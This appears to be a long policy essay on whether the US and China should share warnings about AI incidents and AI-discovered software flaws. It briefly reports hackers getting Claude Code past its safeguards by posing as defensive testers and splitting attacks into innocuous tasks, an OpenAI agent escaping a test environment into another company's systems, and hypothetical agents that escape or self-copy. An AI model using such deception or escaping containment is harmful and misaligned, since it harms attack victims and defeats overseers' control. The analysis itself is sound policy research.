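The hotline had named ministries at each end, while neither government has publicly named any for the AI incident channel. Even so, the hotline did not stay useful. Neither government is known to have used it to warn the other urgently about a flaw, and the agreement never required such warnings. The agreement also did not restrict ordinary espionage, so both countries' spies still had reason to keep collecting flaws.

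### Incidents as accusations

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations worldwide. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers had told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, closed the accounts and notified victims and the authorities before publishing its report.

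A Chinese company with its own coding agent needed to know about that trick, because criminals could fool its agent in the same way. It learned of the trick from a public report that also accused the Chinese government of espionage. A manager in Beijing might reasonably have hesitated to circulate the report, however useful the technical part was. Anthropic has continued to publish cases of misuse, including in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

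In October 2025, China's intelligence ministry made its own accusation that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the official time that banks, power grids and communications networks rely on. By its account, the attackers first exploited a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service in 2022 and later used 42 hacking tools. The ministry did not name the brand, so other owners had no way of knowing that they should check their phones.

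The 2026 dispute over Claude Code began between two companies, Anthropic and Alibaba. In June, Anthropic publicly accused Alibaba of using fake accounts to extract Claude's capabilities (Osmonbekov, 2026). Around the start of July, security researchers posted on Reddit and GitHub that Claude Code contained code that secretly identified Chinese users. Stan (2026) explains in *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* that this code used hidden markers based on the user's time zone and proxy, a server that relays internet traffic.

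On 2 July Alibaba told its staff that it would ban Claude Code from 10 July because of "back-door risks" (Shen, 2026, *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*). All About Industries' *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* (2026) adds that employees had to switch to Alibaba's own coding assistant. The industry ministry's database published its warning on 8 July. Xiao has written that the database's finding prompted Alibaba's ban, but Alibaba announced the ban six days before the warning was published.

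CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that the code could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent. Anthropic replied that the code had been an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. The company had already removed the code.

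"Backdoor" was a somewhat misleading word, because it usually means a hidden way into a system and this code reportedly sent information out. Users still had good reason to object to secret tracking. The notice also gave advice that any engineer could act on, whatever they thought of the accusation. Quartz (2026) reports that it covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, released between 2 April and 29 June, and advised users to remove them or upgrade. But the notice came about a week after the researchers' posts, so it added very little to what specialists already knew.

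### What still crosses

People who find flaws still report them to foreign makers, as Chen did. Response teams also remain in contact. CNCERT/CC has incident-response arrangements with national teams in 31 countries, but it does not publish the list, and Cary and Del Rosso could not tell whether the arrangements cover undisclosed flaws. Huawei's product-security team is listed in a directory run by TF-CSIRT, a European network of response teams, so anyone who finds a flaw in a Huawei product has somewhere to report it.

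Published warnings also cross. In February 2026, a month before CNCERT/CC's public warning about OpenClaw, the industry ministry used its database to advise organisations to check the agent's permissions, passwords and exposure to the internet. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, carried the advice in English. The notice contained no accusations, so readers abroad could use it without taking sides. Foreigners can also learn from the public databases. In 2017, Recorded Future found that the intelligence ministry's database listed 1,746 flaws that the American one did not cover.

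The private warnings that still cross between the US and China tend to help the sender too. Apache's fix for Log4j protected Alibaba's customers along with everyone else's, and Chen, the Alibaba engineer who reported the flaw, did not have to blame anybody to get it fixed. A company whose staff rely on a rival's AI agent has the same incentive to report faults. But Anthropic does not allow the use of Claude Code in China, so an Alibaba engineer who found a dangerous fault in it would have had to admit to breaking the rules in order to report it.

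## Who is told first when AI finds a flaw in software that everyone uses?

In 2026, AI models began finding thousands of serious flaws, some in software and encryption that both blocs rely on. The company that runs the model decides who is told first, sometimes after consulting its own government.

A bank in Shanghai might run its servers on Linux, a free operating system, have a website written in the programming language PHP, and protect payments with ordinary encryption. In 2026 AI found flaws in all three kinds of technology, and the bank's chance of an early warning would have differed for each.

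### Mythos and its early-access partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Nolan (2026) reports that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

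Anthropic named eleven launch partners besides itself:

- cloud, software and device companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft);
- makers of chips and network equipment (Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia);
- security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks);
- a bank, JPMorganChase;
- an open-source body, the Linux Foundation.

More than 40 other organisations received access. By June the partners had found over 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new members included operators of communications networks and other critical infrastructure, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, names Samsung and NATO among them.

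None of these named organisations is Chinese. JPMorganChase could use Mythos to search its own code for flaws, and the bank in Shanghai could not. The Shanghai bank still benefits when Linux maintainers fix a flaw that Mythos found, because anyone can download the patch. But a flaw in its own payment software, or in a product from a Chinese supplier, remains until somebody else finds it. The exclusion therefore harms China most in software that only Chinese organisations use.

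Anthropic does not fully control who gets access to its models. The Commerce Department's licence order in June cut off America's allies as well as its rivals.

Elmgren and Koh report that Mythos became a significant concern for Chinese experts on AI risk. The experts were probably concerned about both the model's abilities and being left out. No attack on a Chinese organisation has been publicly linked to its lack of access to Mythos.

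### PHP2Shell

An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers found two critical flaws in it after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server. The PHP project planned to release its fixes to every country at once. Until then, the people who knew were under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaws secret.

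News of critical PHP vulnerabilities leaked a day early, Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. A forum user who did not know about the restrictions had broken the embargo by accident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Chainguard, an American company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, also shipped fixes before the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) argues that those reports do not withstand scrutiny and that Chainguard was wrong to ship the fixes early.

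The evidence of early attacks is stronger than Barnes allows, though not conclusive. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts before the patches came out on 21 October. A second article, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. If that is right, the forum post came too late to explain them. Someone under the embargo may have leaked the flaws, or attackers may have found them independently, perhaps with AI.

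The bank in Shanghai could install the patches as soon as the BBC could. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide, but many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

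By far the longest delay came before any of this, when a small team of maintainers knew about the bug for two years, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Users in both blocs were equally exposed during that time.

Two weeks after the patches, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI's cybersecurity risks a common challenge and said that countries should write new rules under the United Nations. According to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), Mao was answering a reporter's question about a British warning that China would probably use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. The remarks were not about PHP, but the PHP project's plan to tell every country at once is closer to Mao's position than Anthropic's choice of partners is.

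### The cryptography results

Much of today's encryption depends on arithmetic that is easy to do but hard to reverse. *AI破解“抗量子密码” 网络安全何以保障* (王, 2026) reproduces an example from Chinese state television: multiplying 17 by 23 to get 391 is easy, but working back from 391 to the two primes is harder. When the primes have several hundred digits, ordinary computers cannot recover them, but a large quantum computer could. NIST therefore published standards in 2024 for "post-quantum" encryption, which should resist such machines. Some of these standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, with extra mathematical structure that speeds up the computation.

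On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. One described a faster quantum attack on certain structured lattices, which an internal Claude model had found. Before publication, Anthropic showed the results to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Chinese researchers could read them on publication, at the same time as most American researchers.

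According to *美国国家安全局被曝要求暂停AI密码学研究* (喻, 2026), the outside cryptographers judged that an attack on the current standards would need far more computation than is practical. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

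Anthropic and OpenAI handled a second set of discoveries very differently from the first. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet today. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

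The companies and the government had been talking since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal centre that tests frontier models, that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials asked them to pause the work, partly because some feared that China would steal it.

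The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's technology chief as saying that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, though he would not name them. Cloudflare, an American company that carries a large amount of internet traffic, received a private briefing on 2 December. The public heard the same day, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

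The Shanghai bank could read that advice within hours. Acting on it is harder because China has not finished choosing its own post-quantum standards, so a bank that wants to wait for them has nothing to switch to yet. China opened an international competition in February 2025 and published 119 proposals for testing in September 2026.

The known harm so far has come from confusion over conflicting warnings. The NSA described a major threat in its own notice, but said in a joint statement with two other agencies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of such conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and Bitcoin fell to a two-year low.

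### How China read the American warnings

Chinese journalists noticed the contradiction quickly. *多家AI企业取得密码学新发现，美国国家安全局警告* (2026), from the news site Phoenix, appeared just before 7 a.m. Beijing time on 3 December, when it was still 2 December in Washington. It relayed a Reuters report that the two statements differed on how serious the danger was and named neither the affected systems nor the companies. Xinhua's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026) followed that day.

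*今日视点丨针对近期AI进展对加密技术的可能影响，美政企两界密集发声* (胡, 2026), an article in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, concludes from the plurals "companies" and "discoveries" in the American statements that there was more to come than Anthropic's papers. That was correct, although Anthropic and OpenAI had confirmed it two days before the article came out. The article also quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who advised people on social media to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key encryption, was affected.

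The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported a more specific guess from the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who noticed that the NSA's guidance concentrated on one widely used elliptic curve, P-256, and suspected that it was the weak one. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, played this down. The guess may be wrong, but it shows that a government cannot easily tell its own operators what to replace without giving foreign readers a clue about the flaw.

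State television used the lattice papers to argue for Chinese standards. Wang Anyu, a researcher at Tsinghua, told viewers that the attack was theoretical but that the mathematical structure behind the main American standards was less secure than people had thought. The report then described a Tsinghua design that avoids that structure.

Chinese researchers also showed that their own models can find such flaws. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report by researchers in Finland and China that lists 556 security findings in the proposals for China's new standards. Chinese models helped with 63 of them, 25 of which were critical, and a Z.ai model contributed to 56. Shanghai AI Laboratory separately told the designers of three proposals about weaknesses that its own model had found. Disclosing these flaws carried little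 risk because nobody relies on the proposals yet.

| Question | Mythos early access | PHP2Shell | Lattice papers | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the flaws? | Anthropic and its partners, using Mythos | Researchers using OpenAI and Google models | An internal Anthropic model | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Who heard first? | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | The PHP project and others under the embargo | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government, later Britain's NCSC |
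| Who was left out? | Most of the world; no named partner is Chinese | Ordinary users in every country | Everyone else, until publication | Almost everyone, including China |
| How long before everyone knew? | It varies with each flaw | Word leaked a day before the planned date | Everyone could read them from 30 November | Probably months, and the details are still secret |
| What harm followed? | None publicly known | Restricted websites and some attacks | None publicly known | Market falls |

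### Should allies hear first?

The best reason to tell only a few trusted organisations is that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each had a hypothetical 0.5% chance of leaking a flaw, the chance of a leak would be about 22% with 50 recipients and about 63% with 200. PHP2Shell shows how little it takes for a flaw to leak. American companies also worry about Chinese recipients in particular, because Beijing may expect them to pass an unpatched flaw to a ministry.

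A small group can also fix a flaw faster. Only Microsoft can properly fix Windows, and a bank that hears about a Windows flaw before a patch exists can do little except switch off the affected feature.

But these are reasons to tell whoever can make the repair, wherever they are. NATO is an ally, but it doesn't make an operating system. Huawei and Alibaba make products that other people depend on and that only they can fix. An unpatched server in Shanghai also endangers people outside China, because criminals can take it over and use it to attack a hospital in Ohio.

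Secrecy may not delay discovery by others for long either. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in today's encryption separately, which suggests that a third laboratory could do the same. In their joint statement, they concede that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Chinese codebreakers find the weaknesses themselves, the secrecy will mainly have kept Chinese banks from learning about them.

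Excluding the other side also gives it a reason to do the same. A Chinese laboratory that finds a flaw in American software could tell Chinese companies first and cite Glasswing as a precedent. Beijing has drafted an export list and has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models. Neither step was clearly a response to Glasswing, so retaliation remains a risk, with no clear example so far.

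The NSA may soon make the order in which people are warned more official. Reuters reported on 6 December that the agency was discussing security clearances for some cryptography researchers and an arrangement to see important findings first. The NSA protects American networks, but it also breaks foreign codes. If it always hears first, Chinese officials will reasonably suspect that it uses the time before others are warned to read their traffic.

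The PHP project's plan was about right for a flaw that somebody can patch. The project would tell a small group of people who could fix the flaw, then release the patch to every country at once. Anthropic could follow the same plan for Chinese products without giving a rival access to Mythos. It could scan the products itself and privately send each maker only the flaws in its own code, as researchers already do when they find flaws by hand.

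A flaw in the mathematics of an encryption algorithm is harder to handle, because there is no patch and replacing the encryption takes years. The bank in Shanghai needs to know which algorithm to replace first, not how the attack works, but Washington has not named the algorithm. Naming it would help the bank's engineers, but every hostile intelligence service would also learn where to look.

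## When does it pay to warn a rival, and will the rival believe it?

Suppose an American laboratory discovers that its AI agent can escape from a test environment, and suspects that a Chinese laboratory is about to make the same mistake. The American laboratory has a selfish reason to warn it, because an escaped Chinese agent could get into an American hospital's network. But the warning might reveal something valuable, and the Chinese laboratory might not believe it.

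### What a warning gains and what it costs

In a simple model, a warning pays if q × d × H is greater than C, where:

- q is the chance that the rival believes the warning;
- d is the fall in the chance of the rival repeating the accident, if it does believe it;
- H is the harm that the accident would do to the sender;
- C is the cost of telling.

Suppose an accident would cost the United States $10 billion, and a warning would cut the chance of it from 60% to 20% (d = 0.4). The warning is worth $4 billion if the rival is sure to believe it, and $2 billion if q is 0.5. If sending it costs $3 billion, the warning pays only if q is above 0.75. The United States bears most of that cost even if the rival ignores the warning, because the rival has still read it.

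A 60% chance of repeating an accident is high. If the chance is only 5% without a warning, d cannot exceed 0.05 and the warning is worth at most $500 million.

H covers only the sender's own losses. A Chinese coding agent that deletes Chinese customers' files does Americans almost no harm, so by this formula nobody in America would bother to warn about it. The case for warning is much stronger for failures that cross borders, such as an escaped agent or a flaw in software that both countries use. The formula understates the gain for a sender that hopes for a warning in return and overstates it for one that would benefit from its rival's troubles.

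A warning can also be worth much less to the laboratory that gives it than to the laboratory's country. If the laboratory would bear only 1% of the $10 billion, a warning with q at 0.5 is worth $20 million to the laboratory and $2 billion to the country. If giving the warning cost the laboratory $50 million, it would keep quiet unless the government protected or paid it.

C has four main parts:

- **Leaked capability.** An account of how an agent escaped may help the rival to build an equally skilful one.
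- **Exposed weakness.** The rival learns which safeguards fail, and could attack them before the sender has replaced them.
- **Embarrassment.** Customers, regulators and politicians may find out that the sender's product failed.
- **Revealed intelligence sources.** If American spies discovered a fault in a Chinese model, a warning could help Beijing to find out how.

More detail makes a warning easier to believe and more useful, but it also reveals more to the rival. The figures below are invented to show the trade-off when H is $10 billion.

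| Message | q | d | Gain | C | Gain minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line alert | 0.3 | 0.1 | $0.3 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Description of the fault and its fix | 0.5 | 0.3 | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Full prompts and logs | 0.9 | 0.4 | $3.6 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.1 billion |

With these numbers the sender does best with the description, although the logs would prevent more accidents.

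### Why a rival may suspect a trick

If a false alarm persuaded a Chinese laboratory to pause a model for a month, its American competitors would gain a month. Chinese officials are alert to this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI in September 2026, Beijing's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026). Donald Trump, by contrast, denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

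The official talks met with similar distrust before they began. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster warned the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this problem in general terms. A sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If the two want somewhat different things, the sender will say only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

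Suppose the danger from a fault is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the receiver wants its level of caution to match the danger. The sender wants the receiver to be 10 points more cautious than that, perhaps because caution slows the receiver down. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the receiver's caution and the level that side prefers. The message "the danger is 60" is not credible, because a sender who knew the danger was 50 would say the same thing to get 60 points of caution.

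The sender can credibly convey only whether the danger is below or above 30. The receiver then sets its caution level at the middle of that range, which is 15 or 65. A sender who knows the danger is exactly 30 wants a caution level of 40, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the sender wants 25 or more points of extra caution, the receiver should ignore everything it says.

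Crawford and Sobel found that messages become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything if its interests match the receiver's, but can convey nothing if its gain is always the receiver's loss. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that players' messages in the laboratory also became less informative as their preferences diverged, although the theory's best outcome did not fully explain their behavior.

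The interests of the United States and China partly align, since both would suffer from an escaped agent, but each would gain from the other's delay. A sender can reduce this conflict of interest by asking for less. It has little reason to lie to get a rival to check a permission setting, which takes an hour, but more reason to lie to get the rival to stop training its next model, which could set the rival back months.

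### What makes a warning checkable

Crawford and Sobel's sender can lie freely, and the receiver has no way of checking. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such "cheap talk" with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can hold information back but cannot lie. A warning about an AI failure can come close to verifiable disclosure if it has some of these features:

- It includes a test that the recipient can run, such as a prompt that makes an agent delete an invented customer's files.
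- It names the product, version and settings in which the fault appeared.
- It recommends a cheap fix that leaves the recipient's other work alone.
- The sender has visibly taken the same precaution, preferably at some cost to itself.
- An independent tester has reproduced the fault.

The test is the most valuable item on the list because a Chinese laboratory can run it on its own agent. If that agent deletes the files, the laboratory's engineers don't need to trust the Americans or examine an American model. They would want to run the test on an isolated machine, though, in case it contained an attack.

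Finding a tester both sides accept is harder. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that a neutral body set safety standards for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors check models against them. The checks would also cover Chinese open-source models, and American law could stop websites such as Hugging Face from hosting foreign models that had not passed. These auditors would have the skills to confirm a warning, but Beijing might not see them as neutral if they also controlled access to the American market.

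Even a warning that passes every check can mislead by omission. A laboratory could send truthful reports of small faults for a year and say nothing about a large one.

### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

A true warning can also do harm if it reveals too much to the rival about who is ahead. Researchers call true information that can cause harm an information hazard, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical example.

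In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

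The risk depends on what the teams know. For two teams, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, when enmity is high and capabilities vary widely, the race is most dangerous if each team knows both teams' capabilities. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners mainly when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When enmity is lower and capabilities vary little, it is safer for both teams to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own. The race is never most dangerous when neither team knows even its own capability,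 but real laboratories always know something about their own.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. The higher the number m in the model, the more decisive a small lead is. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

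States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut corners. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9), public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. This assumption is more realistic for AI, because a laboratory in second place can still lose control of an agent.

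Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's capabilities. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shared its real capabilities.

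However, knowing that they are behind may not calm everyone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the opposite tendency.

### Why news of an accident is different

Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. studied knowledge of capabilities, not of accidents. In their models, racers already know exactly how much risk each precaution removes, run a single race with fixed capabilities, and don't choose what to reveal. Real laboratories release new models every few months and are often surprised by what goes wrong.

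A rival would learn very little about who is ahead from a report that a coding agent deletes files when it misreads a request. If the report includes a fix that takes little effort, the rival gets more safety for the same loss of speed, which should lower the risk in both models. The rival might then feel safer and rush its next release, but that seems a poor reason to withhold the warning and let it repeat a known accident.

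An accident can also reveal that everyone has underestimated the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that would prefer to stop when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, but only if their rivals stop too. If they can't observe one another well, each keeps going, hoping the others will give up first. A warning would therefore do more good if it came with evidence that the sender had already stopped the dangerous work.

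Some accident reports reveal what a model can do. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach showed every competitor that OpenAI's agents could get out of a test environment and into another company's systems. In a private report, a laboratory could describe the open permission and how to close it without revealing how skilled the model was. That is harder when the skill is the danger, as with a model that finds new ways to copy itself.

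### Where rivals could cooperate at lower risk

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) break down the risks of cooperation similarly in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They ask whether joint work on AI safety would advance AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. They leave out embarrassment, which probably matters more to companies than to researchers.

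| Area of cooperation | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

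Protocols carry little risk because they mostly record what all sides already know. Verification means confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a laboratory used to train a model, and it rarely improves the model. But inspectors in a data centre might learn how its security works, and a partner could plant a hidden flaw in the verification tools that would let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

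Evaluations are harder to share because a good test has to draw out the most a model can do. Telling a model to "think step by step" significantly improved its performance on many tasks, so a technique that helps a tester can also help a rival improve its product. Testing a model for dangerous weapons or hacking skills takes specialist knowledge that governments guard closely. Shared infrastructure could include large computers, which a partner could use to build something harmful.

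Bucknall and colleagues put standards for AI incidents under protocols, the easiest area for cooperation. Governments could agree on what an incident is, how serious it must be to report and who should receive what information, all without disclosing an actual failure. The reports themselves may be riskier, because one that contains the prompts that made a model misbehave is much more like an evaluation than a standard is.

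The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and they cover only risks. An area with moderate risks might still be worth pursuing if the benefits were large.

### The case against sharing with China

A sceptic can accept the formula and still oppose warning China. American laboratories have the most capable models, so they will usually meet a new danger first and give most of the warnings. Chinese laboratories would receive hard-won lessons without giving anything in return, and could use them to catch up. The Chinese government might exploit a flaw before anyone fixed it, a serious worry when Washington already accuses it of cyberattacks. And if Beijing sent no warnings back, Americans could not tell whether China had had no incidents or officials had hidden them.

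The sceptic could add that an autocratic government may not do much with a warning. Emery-Xu and colleagues show in a model that if autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, autocracies take more risks, and so does a democracy racing against one. But they assume this difference between regimes, based on research into military casualties, and don't measure it for technology.

These are good arguments against handing over full logs, methods for testing dangerous abilities or access to the most powerful models. MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour cooperation, also want American models kept off the agenda. They report that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

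The arguments against warning a rival are much weaker when the warning is only a short description of a fault and its fix. Such a warning gives away little, and preventing an accident that would cost Americans $10 billion is worthwhile even if Beijing never shares a warning in return. The harm to Americans may also be greater than sceptics assume, because many American companies run Chinese models. MacCarthy mentions Airbnb and the coding tool Cursor as examples. A dangerous fault in an Alibaba model could affect American customers even if no model escaped and nobody attacked.

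Former officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, say that safety talks with China also offer Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing would learn the same about America. Thorbecke thinks this is useful for both, because a government that can see what its rival fears and is doing about it has less excuse to race ahead recklessly.

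Sceptics also worry that China would demand something in return, such as easier access to chips. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a "parallel" exchange, in which each side shares its methods for finding and reducing risks and neither makes its own precautions depend on the other's. Export controls would not be part of the exchange. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter controls on technology exports but still thinks the two countries can cooperate on AI safety. McGuire hopes for more than they do, including agreements that would place some limits on China's AI and modest ones on America's.

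The worry about Beijing's silence is harder to answer. If American engineers found a serious fault in a Chinese open-weight model that its developer must have known about, they would have evidence of concealment, but they can't check for accidents with unreleased models in this way.

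## What happened when rivals shared warnings about other dangerous technologies?

Since the 1960s the United States has exchanged safety information with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia and China, about nuclear weapons, warships, military aircraft and satellites. Some of these arrangements kept working through serious crises, but in others communication stopped when it was needed.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

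A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept weapons in allied countries, where a thief or a rogue officer might get hold of one. It also wanted the Soviet Union to have them, since a Soviet missile launched without orders would kill just as many Americans as one launched on orders. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, explained the idea in a public speech without giving away the designs.

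Three decades later, Chinese nuclear scientists were interested in the same technology, but Washington refused to help. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares the two decisions and attributes much of the difference to changes in the locks. The early ones were simple enough that competent engineers could build their own after hearing the idea. By the 1990s, American locks were far more complex and sat deep inside the weapon, so useful help would have required specialists from both countries to work closely together and might have revealed how American warheads worked.

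This is persuasive, but the decisions were 30 years apart and the politics differed. By the late 1990s, American politicians were accusing China of stealing warhead secrets. It is also hard to know how much the 1962 speech taught Soviet engineers, who could have thought of a lock themselves.

Joint work is more fragile than a shared idea, which nobody can take back when relations get worse. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the United States and China began to cooperate on civil nuclear safety and security soon after their political opening in the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer and eager to learn. In 2016 they opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helps to keep unofficial expert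 talks going. Experts from those talks met at the centre in July 2026.

### The hotline and the risk reduction centres

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington sent urgent messages home by telegram. The ambassador later recalled praying that the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office and not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Ruhl (2024) tells this story in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* to explain why the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963. Both had just come close to a nuclear war that neither wanted. In 1971 they also agreed on the importance of using the line to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons.

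Leaders used the hotline during the Six Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ruhl, who favours hotlines, concedes that their effect is hard to judge because most of the messages are secret and nobody can know what would have happened without the lines.

The hotline was for emergencies. In 1983 a group led by senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would watch for nuclear dangers around the clock, help to manage crises and discuss each side's nuclear doctrine. The governments agreed to a much narrower role in September 1987. Their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry, would mainly pass on the messages that arms control agreements required. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite CIA reports that the Soviet negotiators had insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

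The narrow version handled a lot of messages. The American centre exchanged 1,800 with Moscow in its first year. From 2017 to 2022, by the centre's own figures, the two sides exchanged 12,892 notifications, about six a day, under New START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons. Staff also test the line every two hours, so they would soon notice if it failed or if nobody was at the other end.

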